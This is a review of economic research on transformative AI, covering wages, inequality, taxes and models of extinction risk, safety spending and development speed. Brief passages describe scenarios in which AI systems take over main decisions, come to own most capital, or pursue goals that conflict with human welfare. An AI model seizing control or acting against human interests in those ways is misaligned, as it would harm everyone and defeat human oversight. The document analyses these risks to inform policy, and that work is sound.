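Y = 1/[f²/K + (1 − f)²]

w = (1 − f)²Y²

The formulas apply until each automated task has as many machines as each remaining task has workers, which happens when f reaches K/(K + 1). Beyond that point workers earn no scarcity premium, so a worker and a machine each earn 1.

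| Tasks automated | Output, 4 machines per worker | Wage, 4 machines per worker | Wage, 16 machines per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 2.25 | 2.6 |
| 60% | 4 | 2.56 | 4.8 |
| 80% | 5 | 1 | 6.25 |
| 90% | 5 | 1 | 2.7 |
| 100% | 5 | 1 | 1 |

With four machines per worker, wages peak when machines do about 55 percent of the tasks. As machines go from doing 60 percent of the tasks to 80 percent, output still grows by a quarter, but labour's share of it falls from 64 to 20 percent. With 16 machines per worker, wages rise much further before they collapse.

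If machines can do every task, no amount of investment prevents wages from collapsing. With unlimited machines, the wage would be 100 when machines could do 90 percent of tasks and 1 when they could do them all. As long as some tasks still need people, those tasks limit the output of the whole economy, so employers pay a great deal for them.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, output and wages both grow by about 2 percent a year. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up, while growth reaches 18 percent a year. If machines can do everything within five years, wages collapse after about three. In the last scenario, AI quickly takes over a large block of work but a long tail of difficult tasks remains. Wages collapse, then start to recover around year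 nine, once investment has caught up.

Korinek and Suh's formulas and parameters imply that if some tasks always remain unautomated, wages keep growing as long as machines take over less than 18 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Wages grow fastest when machines take over 9 percent a year. Both rates are high because they assume that a machine in a fully automated economy produces half its own value every year, which makes investment very rewarding. If it produced a fifth of its value, the rates would be 3 and 1.5 percent.

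A government could also slow automation. In the 20-year scenario, slowing it from year 14 keeps wages growing, but the country eventually gives up almost all the output that full automation would have brought. Taxing the owners of machines and sharing the money could in principle leave everyone better off than slowing automation would.

### Wages at the cost of compute

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AGI can do any job if it has enough compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. (Restrepo sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council.) If the compute needed to replicate an hour of a translator's work rents for $15, no employer will keep paying a translator more than $15 an hour. But the wage doesn't fall to zero, because an hour of the translator's work is still worth the $15 of compute it saves.

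Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality, which need not. In his model, AI eventually performs every kind of bottleneck work, possibly alongside people. Supplementary work may remain entirely human, but the cost of compute limits wages there too.

Labour's share of income then shrinks towards zero because compute keeps growing while the number of people doesn't, though this could take a while. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a human brain and about 10²¹ for all the computers in the economy. On those figures, compute would have to double 16 to 22 times to match five billion workers, and labour could still receive up to half of all income at that point.

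Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as before AGI. If they earned less, some of them could set up a zone without AI, work as they used to and earn their old wages. This result is compatible with Korinek and Suh's wage collapse because Restrepo's comparison is with an economy that has no compute at all. In the table, a worker without machines earns 1, and the collapse brings wages back to 1 but no lower, so a worker who was earning 2.56 loses most of her pay.

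The proof also assumes that people and compute are the only scarce resources, but a zone without AI would have to compete with data centres for land and energy. Restrepo replies that total income from wages and land would still rise, though that doesn't help a worker who rents her home.

Wages can keep growing if AI also does research. With compute growing at 20 percent a year and returns to research of 0.5, Restrepo's formulas imply that output grows at 30 percent a year and wages at 10 percent. Workers would become much richer, but their share of income would fall toward zero because wages grow more slowly than output.

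How abruptly automation cuts pay depends on whether compute or algorithms are scarce. If compute is scarce, companies automate gradually. If they have plenty of compute but lack the right algorithm, one breakthrough can automate a profession's last task and suddenly cut its pay.

### Who owns the machines

Korinek and Suh's model has a single representative household, standing for the whole population, that owns all the capital. When wages collapse, this household receives the income from the machines instead, so the collapse harms nobody. In reality, ownership is far less equal. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites American Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in listed companies. A coefficient of 0 means perfect equality, and 1 means one person has everything.

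Income can become more concentrated when labour's share of it falls, even if ownership doesn't change. Suppose the richest tenth of people earn 20 percent of wages and own 90 percent of capital. They get 48 percent of all income when labour's share is 60 percent, and 83 percent when it is 10 percent.

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that ownership would also become more concentrated. The economist Thomas Piketty claimed in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because capital such as hammers loses value when there are too few workers to use it. Machines that can work without people would remove this limit. For example, suppose two families start with equal fortunes. One earns 10 percent a year and reinvests most of it, so its fortune grows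 by 8 percent a year, while the other's grows by 1 percent. After 50 years, the first family is about 28 times as rich as the second.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht replies to two of their claims: that labour's share of income will go to zero, and that a global progressive tax on capital is then essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. He finds it hard to keep the parts of the argument separate, including how fast equipment wears out and who ultimately pays a tax, both of which matter. For example, if chips worth $100 earn $40 a year but $25 goes on replacing old ones, the owner's fortune can grow by at most 15 percent a year.

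Economists often object to capital taxes because less investment means lower wages. In the table, workers facing 80 percent automation earn 6.25 with 16 machines each but only 1 with four machines each. But once machines can do everything, the wage is 1 in both cases, so the tax no longer lowers wages. The objection is therefore weakest in the future that Trammell and Patel describe, although lower investment would still leave less output to share.

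The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Dos Capital* that their forecast depends on many other assumptions, such as that the world will still support human life and be stable enough for heirs to keep their property. He doubts that all of them will hold.

In Forethought's *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, Trammell suggests that poorer countries could also lose their usual way of catching up. They have often attracted investment with cheap labour, which would matter much less to a company that needed no workers.

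### What governments could tax

Rich countries raise most of their revenue from labour income. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, warn that this tax base may shrink just when more people need support. In an example with four machines per worker, a 40 percent tax on wages raises 1.02 per worker when machines do 60 percent of the tasks. When machines do 80 percent, the same tax raises only 0.4, although output is higher. Even a 100 percent wage tax would then raise less than the 40 percent tax did at the lower level of automation.

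In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) suggest relying mainly on consumption taxes while AI is displacing workers. Owners of capital also pay these taxes when they spend, and a constant rate doesn't discourage saving. Suppose consumption is taxed at 25 percent and savings earn 10 percent a year. Someone with $100 can buy goods worth $80 now or $88 in a year, so waiting still brings 10 percent more. A 40 percent tax on investment income would cut that gain to 6 percent. Korinek and Lockwood also distinguish final services from productive investment. On that principle, a government could tax a family's AI tutor but not the AI that a manufacturer uses to design turbines.

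A drawback of taxing consumption is that rich people spend a smaller share of their income. An owner who reinvests everything pays nothing until she starts to spend. AI systems could also come to use much of the economy's output, which a tax on human consumption wouldn't cover. For this later stage, Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing autonomous AGI to harvesting a growing resource. Taxing too much early on leaves less to tax later, so the best tax rate depends on how much people discount the future.

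Governments could also tax rents, meaning income from scarce assets that would exist even if they earned their owners less. According to a third-party summary, *Korinek & Lockwood — Public Finance in the Age of AI*, the primer favours high taxes on rents from unimproved land, radio spectrum and unique datasets, while exempting the normal return on investment.

Growiec and colleagues compare how several policies would affect inequality once AI can perform all essential work. Except in the first row, the government pays out the revenue as a basic income.

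| Policy | Income inequality | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Give everyone a share of capital | Lower | People must not be able to sell their shares |
| Tax capital, including compute | Lower | Owners can move capital abroad |
| Sell permits to build compute and robots | Lower | The state must monitor construction |
| Tax consumption | Somewhat lower | The tax does not target capital |
| Tax land or energy | Somewhat lower | Natural resources earn under 5 percent of income |
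| Tax the use of AI models | Unchanged | AI software's share of income shrinks |

The last row reflects an argument by Growiec and colleagues that software can quickly spread to all available hardware, so hardware becomes the bottleneck and its owners receive nearly all the income. A tax on AI use might work well at first, because the ownership of AI companies is especially concentrated, but it would later raise very little. The analysis leaves open whether a few companies will keep enough market power to charge high prices for their models, which would make this conclusion less certain.

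Growiec and colleagues also leave open how people's saving responds to taxes, so they can say which policies reduce inequality but not how much each would reduce growth. That effect on growth is central to the case for consumption taxes.

A further problem for a country without AI companies is that much of the income from AI goes to foreign owners. Growiec and colleagues discuss a proposal to make companies pay into a public fund based on their sales in the country, because sales are harder to move than capital.

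### The labour market so far

The evidence on jobs is mixed. The August 2026 update of a Stanford payroll study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Other causes, such as weak hiring in technology companies, could explain part of the gap. Ruan cites one study that found lower employment in American local labour markets that adopted AI, and another, by Humlum and Vestergaard, that found only small effects on earnings and hours in the first years of chatbots. These findings are little help in predicting a later collapse. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise before they fall, so healthy wages today are consistent with both hopeful and bleak scenarios.

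### Political power

These models treat taxes as something a government can choose. But workers have political influence partly because they can strike and because the state depends on their taxes. Restrepo says the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, whereas after AGI nobody would miss our work. He is writing about meaning and purpose, but the same change would make strikes useless. A government that got its revenue from a few owners of compute would also have more reason to listen to them than to everyone else.

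Growiec and colleagues note that owners would lobby for a basic income that grows more slowly than their own incomes. Suppose a basic income starts at 20 percent of national income and grows by 10 percent a year while the economy grows by 18 percent. After 30 years the payment is 17 times as large but only about 2.4 percent of national income. Recipients would be far richer than before but have very little economic weight. Giving everyone a share of capital would avoid this decline, because the payments would rise with the owners' income, but it would still depend on a government that respected the shares.

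The policy comparison also assumes that people stay in control of AI. Growiec and colleagues describe another scenario, in which AI systems gradually come to own most of the capital. Inequality among people might then fall, because the income that used to make some of them rich would go to AI systems.

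## How much extinction risk economic gains could justify

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of human extinction a social planner should accept in exchange for much faster growth. The answer depends heavily on how much rich people gain from becoming richer.

### When to switch off a dangerous AI

In Jones's first model, an AI makes consumption grow at rate g while it runs, but each year it kills everyone with probability δ. The planner chooses in advance how many years, T, to run it. For simplicity, all the growth and risk arrive at once, and survivors then consume the same amount every year forever.

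Let u(c) be the utility of a year of life at consumption c, on a scale where death is 0. If consumption starts at 1, the planner chooses T to maximise

exp(−δT) × u(exp(gT))

Running the AI slightly longer raises survivors' consumption at rate g, which is worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of an extra unit of consumption. It also adds a risk δ of losing u(c). The planner should stop when the gain equals the loss, which is when

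u(c) / [c × u′(c)] = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Population size and the discount rate drop out because they multiply the gain and the loss equally.

American agencies value a life at about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, or about 6 times average annual consumption of $40,000. Jones sets the growth rate g at 10 percent, a deliberately generous assumption about AI, and tries two made-up values of the extinction risk δ. If δ is 1 percent, g/δ is 10, so the planner runs the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at 10 years of consumption. If δ is 2 percent, g/δ is 5, and the planner never switches the AI on because a year of life is already worth more than 5 years of consumption.

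### Curvature

How long it takes the value of life to rise from 6 to 10 depends on the curvature of utility, γ. When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. When γ is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before. With δ at 1 percent, Jones gets these results:

| Curvature γ | Value of a year of life | Years of AI | Final consumption | Extinction risk |
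|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln c | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

In the first row, ln c has to reach 4, which means people become 55 times as rich. For comparison, American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. In the second row, 7c has to reach 11, which requires c to rise by only 57 percent. Even this short run of AI raises the planner's expected utility by only about 1.4 percent, so it is barely worth having.

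The 40 years in the first row also depend on the economy standing still without AI. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lets ordinary growth of 2 percent continue. The AI then adds only 8 points of growth, and extinction also destroys the ordinary growth that would have followed. With logarithmic utility, the planner should stop when the value of a year of life reaches

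(g − g₀)/δ − g₀/ρ

where g₀ is ordinary growth and ρ is the discount rate. If ρ is 4 percent, this is 7.5, and the planner stops after 15 years instead of 40. If ρ is 1 percent, it is 6, and the planner never starts.

### Why infinite consumption is worth so little

When γ is 2, the utility of a year of life in Jones's model is 7 − 1/c. It is 6 today and cannot exceed 7, however rich people become. A planner offered infinite consumption should therefore risk at most one chance in seven of losing everything. When γ is 3, the maximum utility is 6.5, and the planner should risk at most one chance in thirteen.

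Jones's second model includes ordinary growth of 2 percent and mortality of 1 percent a year. The extinction risk is now a single gamble at the start, and growth unfolds over time. The table shows the highest risk the planner would accept:

| Curvature γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
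| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

The accepted risks for infinite consumption are lower than one in seven and one in thirteen because people would have become richer anyway. If γ is 1 or below, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing, and many economists use values of γ above 1.

The upper limit on utility may not be fixed, though. According to the forum post, Trammell argues that someone with infinite wealth today can live better than someone with infinite wealth a thousand years ago, because there is more to buy. If AI raised the limit from 7 to 14, the largest extinction risk the gains could justify would rise from one in seven to four in seven.

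### Longer lives

Halving mortality justifies much more extinction risk than making people rich, because utility doesn't flatten out as people live longer. Jones's planner discounts at 1 percent a year (after allowing for births), and mortality adds another 1 percent. At a combined 2 percent, a constant benefit of 1 a year is worth 50 in total. Halving mortality lowers the combined rate to 1.5 percent and raises the total to 66.7. A 25 percent risk of extinction would reduce the expected total to 50 again, so longer lives alone justify a risk of up to 25 percent. Higher consumption raises that figure to 29 percent when γ is 2.

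This assumes that mortality would otherwise stay at 1 percent forever. If ordinary medicine would halve it 20 years later, the risk accepted in exchange for longer lives alone falls from 25 to about 8 percent. Jones also notes that a delay that made the AI safer could be better than using it now or never using it. The forum post tests a six-month pause that reduces the annual risk by 5 or 10 percent. The pause is worthwhile only if γ is close to 1 and either the discount rate is low or the reduction is 10 percent. When γ is higher, the planner runs the AI so briefly that making it slightly safer has little benefit.

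### Dangers that come later

Jones's planner either loses everything at the start or is safe. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider dangers that appear later. In their account, extinction can follow if transformative AI arrives (probability p₁), takes over the main decisions (p₂) and has goals that conflict with human welfare (p₃). It can also follow if the AI's goals are good at first but it fails to correct them when circumstances change (p₄). The total probability is

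p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

which is about 19 percent if each is one half.

The AI could ignore people entirely, or pursue a goal that leaves out something they need, such as fresh water. It could supply something that proves deadly, or fail to detect that growth is making the world more dangerous. It could also stop working after people had forgotten how to live without it.

Growiec and Prettner's main case has a curvature of 1.5, a discount rate of 3 percent and growth of 30 percent under AI, compared with 1.75 percent without it. The planner would then develop the AI only under these conditions:

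- If extinction is certain, it comes at least 196 years after the takeover.
- If the only danger is immediate extinction, its probability is below 0.28 percent.
- If the danger comes 50 years later, its probability is below 1.2 percent. (This case also includes an immediate risk of 0.003 percent.)

If the hazard keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner never develops the AI.

The 0.28 percent is far lower than Jones's figures, mainly because Growiec and Prettner put a much higher value on life. They set utility to zero at subsistence, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level, which would put subsistence in a rich country at about a dollar a year. The next table shows the resulting value of life, and how the accepted risk of immediate extinction changes if a year of life is instead worth 6 years of consumption, as in Jones.

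| Curvature | Their implied value of a year of life | Accepted risk | Accepted risk with a value of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

With a value of 6, the planner would also accept certain extinction after about 63 years, rather than 196 years. So the evidence for a limit as low as 0.28 percent is weak, though the accepted risk still falls sharply as curvature rises.

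Growiec and Prettner's comparison also leaves out advanced AI that stays under human control. They argue that explosive growth requires an AI takeover because human decisions would slow the economy down, but AI under human control could still raise growth above 1.75 percent, which would make a takeover less attractive.

### How much to spend on safety

Growiec and Prettner also calculate what the planner would pay to remove the danger. With logarithmic utility, a discount rate of 3 percent and growth of 30 percent, removing a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction is worth 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever. Using Jones's value of life lowers this only to about 80 percent. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. But these figures are for removing the danger completely, and they don't measure how far spending on safety would reduce it.

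*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) includes the effect of spending on the risk. Jones starts with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. The United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP as people cut back their activity to avoid the disease. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones doesn't claim that the response to Covid-19 was the right size, and he notes that the pandemic was short.

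In the main case of his model, there is a 1 percent risk of extinction in ten years' time, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP removes half of that removable part, and spending another removes half of what is left. If a country spends a share s of GDP for ten years, the remaining risk is therefore

1% × [0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5^(10s)]

Jones finds that the best share is 15.8 percent of GDP a year, even if people care only about their own lives. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

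| Assumption | Best share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

The best share is lower at 80 percent effectiveness than at 50 because the country needs less money to do most of the work.

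Jones then runs 10 million simulations, with the initial risk anywhere between 0 and 2 percent and wide ranges for the other assumptions. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averages 8.1 percent. It is at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent, mostly where the risk is small or spending does little to reduce it. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports Jones's view that the United States should spend at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

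But these shares are too high given Jones's own value of life. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and reduce the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent, a reduction worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The shares are too high because the March 2025 version of the paper measures GDP in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years of consumption. When both are measured in years, the best share is zero in the main case, 8.3 percent if the risk is 5 percent, and 15.8 percent if the risk is 10 percent. The same correction would make the best share zero in most of the simulations.

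The case for spending more than today can still be strong. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. The first few billion dollars may also achieve much more than his formula assumes. If $30 billion reduced the risk from 1 percent to 0.99 percent, the benefit to 340 million Americans would be $340 billion, valuing each life at $10 million. For comparison, Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020.

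Nobody knows how much spending on safety would reduce the risk. Jones's simulations assume that spending never increases it, but a commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) notes that many people trying to reduce the risk accuse one another of increasing it. For example, a method that makes systems easier to control might also make them more useful and speed up the race.

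In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) calls Jones's core conclusion "incontrovertible" but notes that he doesn't specify who would spend the money. She suggests that each national government could spend on behalf of its own citizens. That would leave an externality, because safety work protects foreigners too. To a country of 10 million people, the $30 billion programme above would be worth only $10 billion, so it wouldn't pay for the programme alone.

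### Future people and the discount rate

In Jones's second model, the effect of giving more weight to the future depends on whether AI brings only wealth or also reduces mortality. When γ is 2 and AI brings only wealth, a lower discount rate reduces the extinction risk accepted for infinite consumption from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction would prevent all future lives. If AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the accepted risk from 30 to 91 percent, because future generations would live longer too.

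Much of that increase comes from the way the model counts people. The birth rate stays the same while fewer people die, so the population grows faster, and the planner treats each additional person as a gain. The forum post shows that if AI also makes the population grow at rate n, the planner in Jones's first model stops when the value of a year of life reaches g/(δ − n). Population growth of 1 percent a year then cancels a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, so the planner never switches the AI off, even though extinction eventually becomes certain. Those who think the survival of humanity matters more than the number of people will reject this trade-off. A defender of the calculation can reply that the gain from longer lives doesn't depend on adding people. For someone who doesn't discount her own future, doubling her remaining life is worth a 50 percent risk of losing it, if every year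 is equally good.

Discounting also makes distant extinction look almost harmless. At 3 percent a year, extinction in 196 years counts for 0.28 percent as much as extinction today, which is why both numbers appear in Growiec and Prettner's results. The American and British governments use rates of about 2 and 3.5 percent, according to the post. The chance that something else destroys humanity first would justify only a rate well below 0.1 percent, because Growiec and Prettner put humanity's expected lifespan at several hundred thousand years or more if only natural dangers count, and perhaps one or two orders of magnitude less with nuclear and biological weapons. Any higher rate needs another reason, such as impatience, and it is hard to see why the impatience of people alive today should make the deaths of their descendants matter less.

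### Extinction compared with ordinary deaths

Both of Jones's papers treat a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. The two are the same to a person who cares only about her own survival. But in the second case, the survivors can have children and rebuild, and Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse. Growiec and Prettner suggest an evolutionary reason for this view, since reproduction can make up for individual deaths but not for the death of everyone. If extinction is worse than the deaths it involves, all the accepted risks above are too high.

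The value of life is also hard to apply to the whole world, because Jones's figure of 6 is for an average American. When γ is 2, his formula gives a year of life no value if consumption is below one seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. Billions of people live on less than that, and a planner who applied the formula to everyone would count their deaths as no loss, even though most of them clearly want to go on living.

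### Who accepts the risk

People with different incomes or tastes would choose different risks. If the annual extinction risk is 2 percent and γ is 2, an average American would never switch the AI on, but someone with half that consumption would run it for about five years, accepting a 10 percent chance of extinction. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, Jones similarly suggests that poorer countries might accept more risk than rich ones.

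He also warns there that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. Suppose the annual risk is 1 percent, and a developer with logarithmic utility runs the AI for 40 years. For someone whose γ is 2, the result is 22 percent worse than having no AI, even though the survivors are 55 times as rich. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders or company heads to make the decision, and think these people's careers suggest they have unusually little fear of existential risk.

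A planner who adds up everyone's welfare doesn't need anyone's consent. Critics can object that people who stand to gain aren't entitled to risk the lives of others who would refuse. Supporters of faster development can reply that delay also harms people who never agreed to it, including patients who die of diseases that AI might have cured. But the two choices differ because a society that waits can change its mind later.

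## How development speed changes total risk

In Jones's first model, the danger ends as soon as the planner switches the AI off. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that much of the literature likewise treats standing still as perfectly safe. If some existing technology is already dangerous, waiting carries a risk too. They conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. (Aschenbrenner runs an investment firm, Situational Awareness.)

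How far this applies to AI depends on where the danger comes from. State risk builds up the longer we stay at a level of technology. Nuclear weapons, for example, create some chance of war every year they exist. Transition risk comes from each advance to a new level, such as when a developer trains a more capable system whose behaviour nobody can predict.

### Less time in danger

Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage of technology with a catastrophe hazard of 1 percent a year, and is safe afterward. If the passage takes 50 years, the cumulative hazard is 0.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 39 percent. If technology advances twice as fast, the passage takes 25 years and the risk falls to 22 percent.

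The same reasoning works when some levels of technology are more dangerous than others. If δ(A) is the hazard at level A and v(A) is the speed of progress there, the cumulative hazard is

H = ∫ δ(A)/v(A) dA

Doubling the speed over any range of A halves what that range adds to H. Acceleration may raise the annual danger for the people living through it, because they reach the most dangerous levels of A sooner, but they also leave those levels sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024, December version) imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. Each year might then be safer than today, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

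The argument holds only if development eventually reaches a safe stage. If the hazard never falls toward zero, a catastrophe is certain eventually at any speed, and faster progress may only make it happen sooner.

The argument also assumes that everything that affects safety speeds up together. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, the hazard is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology, t is time, and the divisor represents safety measures that improve independently of technology. If A grows like the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard is 2 and humanity has a 14 percent chance of surviving. If A grows in proportion to 1 + t or faster, humanity has no chance of surviving. This example looks closer to the AI race than one in which everything speeds up together, because a company that doubles its own speed doesn't make courts, legislatures or outside safety researchers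 work twice as fast.

### Richer societies buy more safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's other argument is about wealth. As in Jones's models, richer people put a higher value on survival, so they will give up more consumption for safety. In their model, a planner decides what fraction x of potential consumption to keep. The hazard is proportional to

A^α x^β

with β larger than α. At first the planner gives up nothing, and the hazard rises with technology. Later the planner gives up enough to make the hazard fall. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who suggested that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop.

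In their simulation, technology grows by 2 percent a year, the curvature of utility is 1.5, and the hazard is about 0.1 percent a year today. The hazard rises for about 25 more years. Their formulas imply that it peaks a little below 0.2 percent a year and eventually falls by only 0.4 percent of its value each year, so much of the danger comes after the peak. The chance of surviving forever, counted from today, is about 65 percent.

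A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because it would skip ten years with an annual hazard of little more than 0.1 percent. A one-off risk of just over 1 percent from the leap itself would cancel this gain.

Survival is possible in this model only if the curvature is above 1. At lower values, consumption stays so attractive that the planner never cuts the hazard fast enough. The condition that β exceeds α is just as important, because it means a society can always lower the hazard by holding consumption steady and spending all further growth on safety. Greater wealth doesn't help if some technology is too dangerous for any amount of spending to control.

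The philosopher David Thorstad criticised Aschenbrenner's 2020 version for assuming that consumption drives the danger. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, Thorstad thinks the growth of technology is a more plausible source of the worst risks and that, if so, the model gives no strong reason to expect them to fall. In the newer model, technology raises the hazard directly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers his objection, but it does so only in part, because the planner can still always reduce the risk by consuming less, which is the link Thorstad doubted.

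The model's planner also responds perfectly to the danger, unlike real governments. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that policy on existential risk is far from optimal even for a government that discounts the future at a conventional rate. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could overturn their result. They also say their result is no argument against regulating dangerous technologies, since growth helps in their model partly by bringing strict regulation sooner. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites growth models of this kind as a reason to consider giving safety priority over faster growth.

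### When each advance is dangerous

Transition risk, by contrast, does not depend on how quickly the work is done. If ten experiments each have a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 18 percent whether researchers run them over one year or over fifty. Skipping some of the experiments would reduce the risk.

Faster development increases the total hazard from advancing if the hazard per year rises more than in proportion to speed. A hurried developer may, for example, train its next system before it understands the last one. If doubling the speed quadruples the hazard per year, the same advance takes half as long, but its total hazard doubles.

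The table adds transition risk to the 50-year passage. In the third column, the advances add 0.2 to the cumulative hazard at any speed. In the last column, they add 0.2 at normal speed and 0.4 at double speed.

| Speed | State risk only | With a fixed risk per advance | With a risk per advance that rises with speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 63% | 70% | 67% |
| Normal | 39% | 50% | 50% |
| Double | 22% | 36% | 48% |
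| Four times | 12% | 28% | 60% |

In the last column, the safest speed is about 1.6 times normal. But if the state hazard were 0.1 percent a year instead of 1 percent, the safest speed would be half the normal speed. So people who agree about how risky it is to rush AI can still disagree about whether to slow down if they disagree about how dangerous the world is without AI.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the safest growth rate is positive as long as there is any state risk, but that rate could still be far below today's. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, is therefore wrong to conclude from this finding that caution should mean steering development and not slowing it.

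An optimal policy would make speed less dangerous, because the planner would spend more on safety in a more dangerous year. If the hazard rises with speed to the power ζ, a short acceleration without a policy response adds risk when ζ is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that if the planner is already sacrificing consumption for safety, a short acceleration adds risk only when ζ is above 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the β and γ of their simulation.

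They warn that this result depends on one safety measure covering every experiment under way. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases does this, but protective equipment doesn't, because each laboratory needs its own. A general method for controlling AI systems would also cover them all at once. If every new system needed months of its own testing, speed would remain a problem.

### When to launch superintelligence

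Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares superintelligence to heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. The operation might kill him, but so will the disease. Bostrom counts only the people alive now. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the choice is between launching at once and never launching, a launch lengthens the average life whenever

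(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the probability that it kills everyone. The launch is therefore worthwhile at any risk below 97 percent.

The limit is this high mostly because superintelligence is assumed to add 1,400 years. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. With the full 1,400 years but a discount rate of 3 percent, the limit would be 44 percent.

Bostrom then lets the launch risk fall as safety research progresses. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but about 2.5 percent of people die first. If the risk falls at a constant rate k, his assumptions imply that the best time to launch is when it has dropped to

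(m₀ − m₁)/(k + m₀)

where m₀ is the death rate now (1/40) and m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The best waiting times, without discounting, are then:

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
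| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

When safety progress is very slow, launching early is usually better because waiting barely reduces the risk. When safety progress is very fast, the best wait is also short because the risk is soon low.

These numbers depend heavily on counting only existing people. If the aim is instead for humanity to survive, and the only danger in waiting is a 0.1 percent chance each year that something else destroys it, then a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year makes the best wait 29 years rather than eight months. Ordinary deaths are no longer a reason to hurry, because new generations replace the people who die. This calculation follows the rule in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021), which balances the rate of safety improvement against the background hazard. Binder also notes that selfish actors who value their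 own survival should accept greater risks than humanity should.

Bostrom chose the narrower premise deliberately. In a forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had also planned to analyse the aim of minimising existential risk but left it for future work, and that other important factors would affect the best timeline. Even if only existing people count, the calculation is incomplete, because they care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. For example, many parents would refuse a gamble that gave them centuries of life if it might kill their children.

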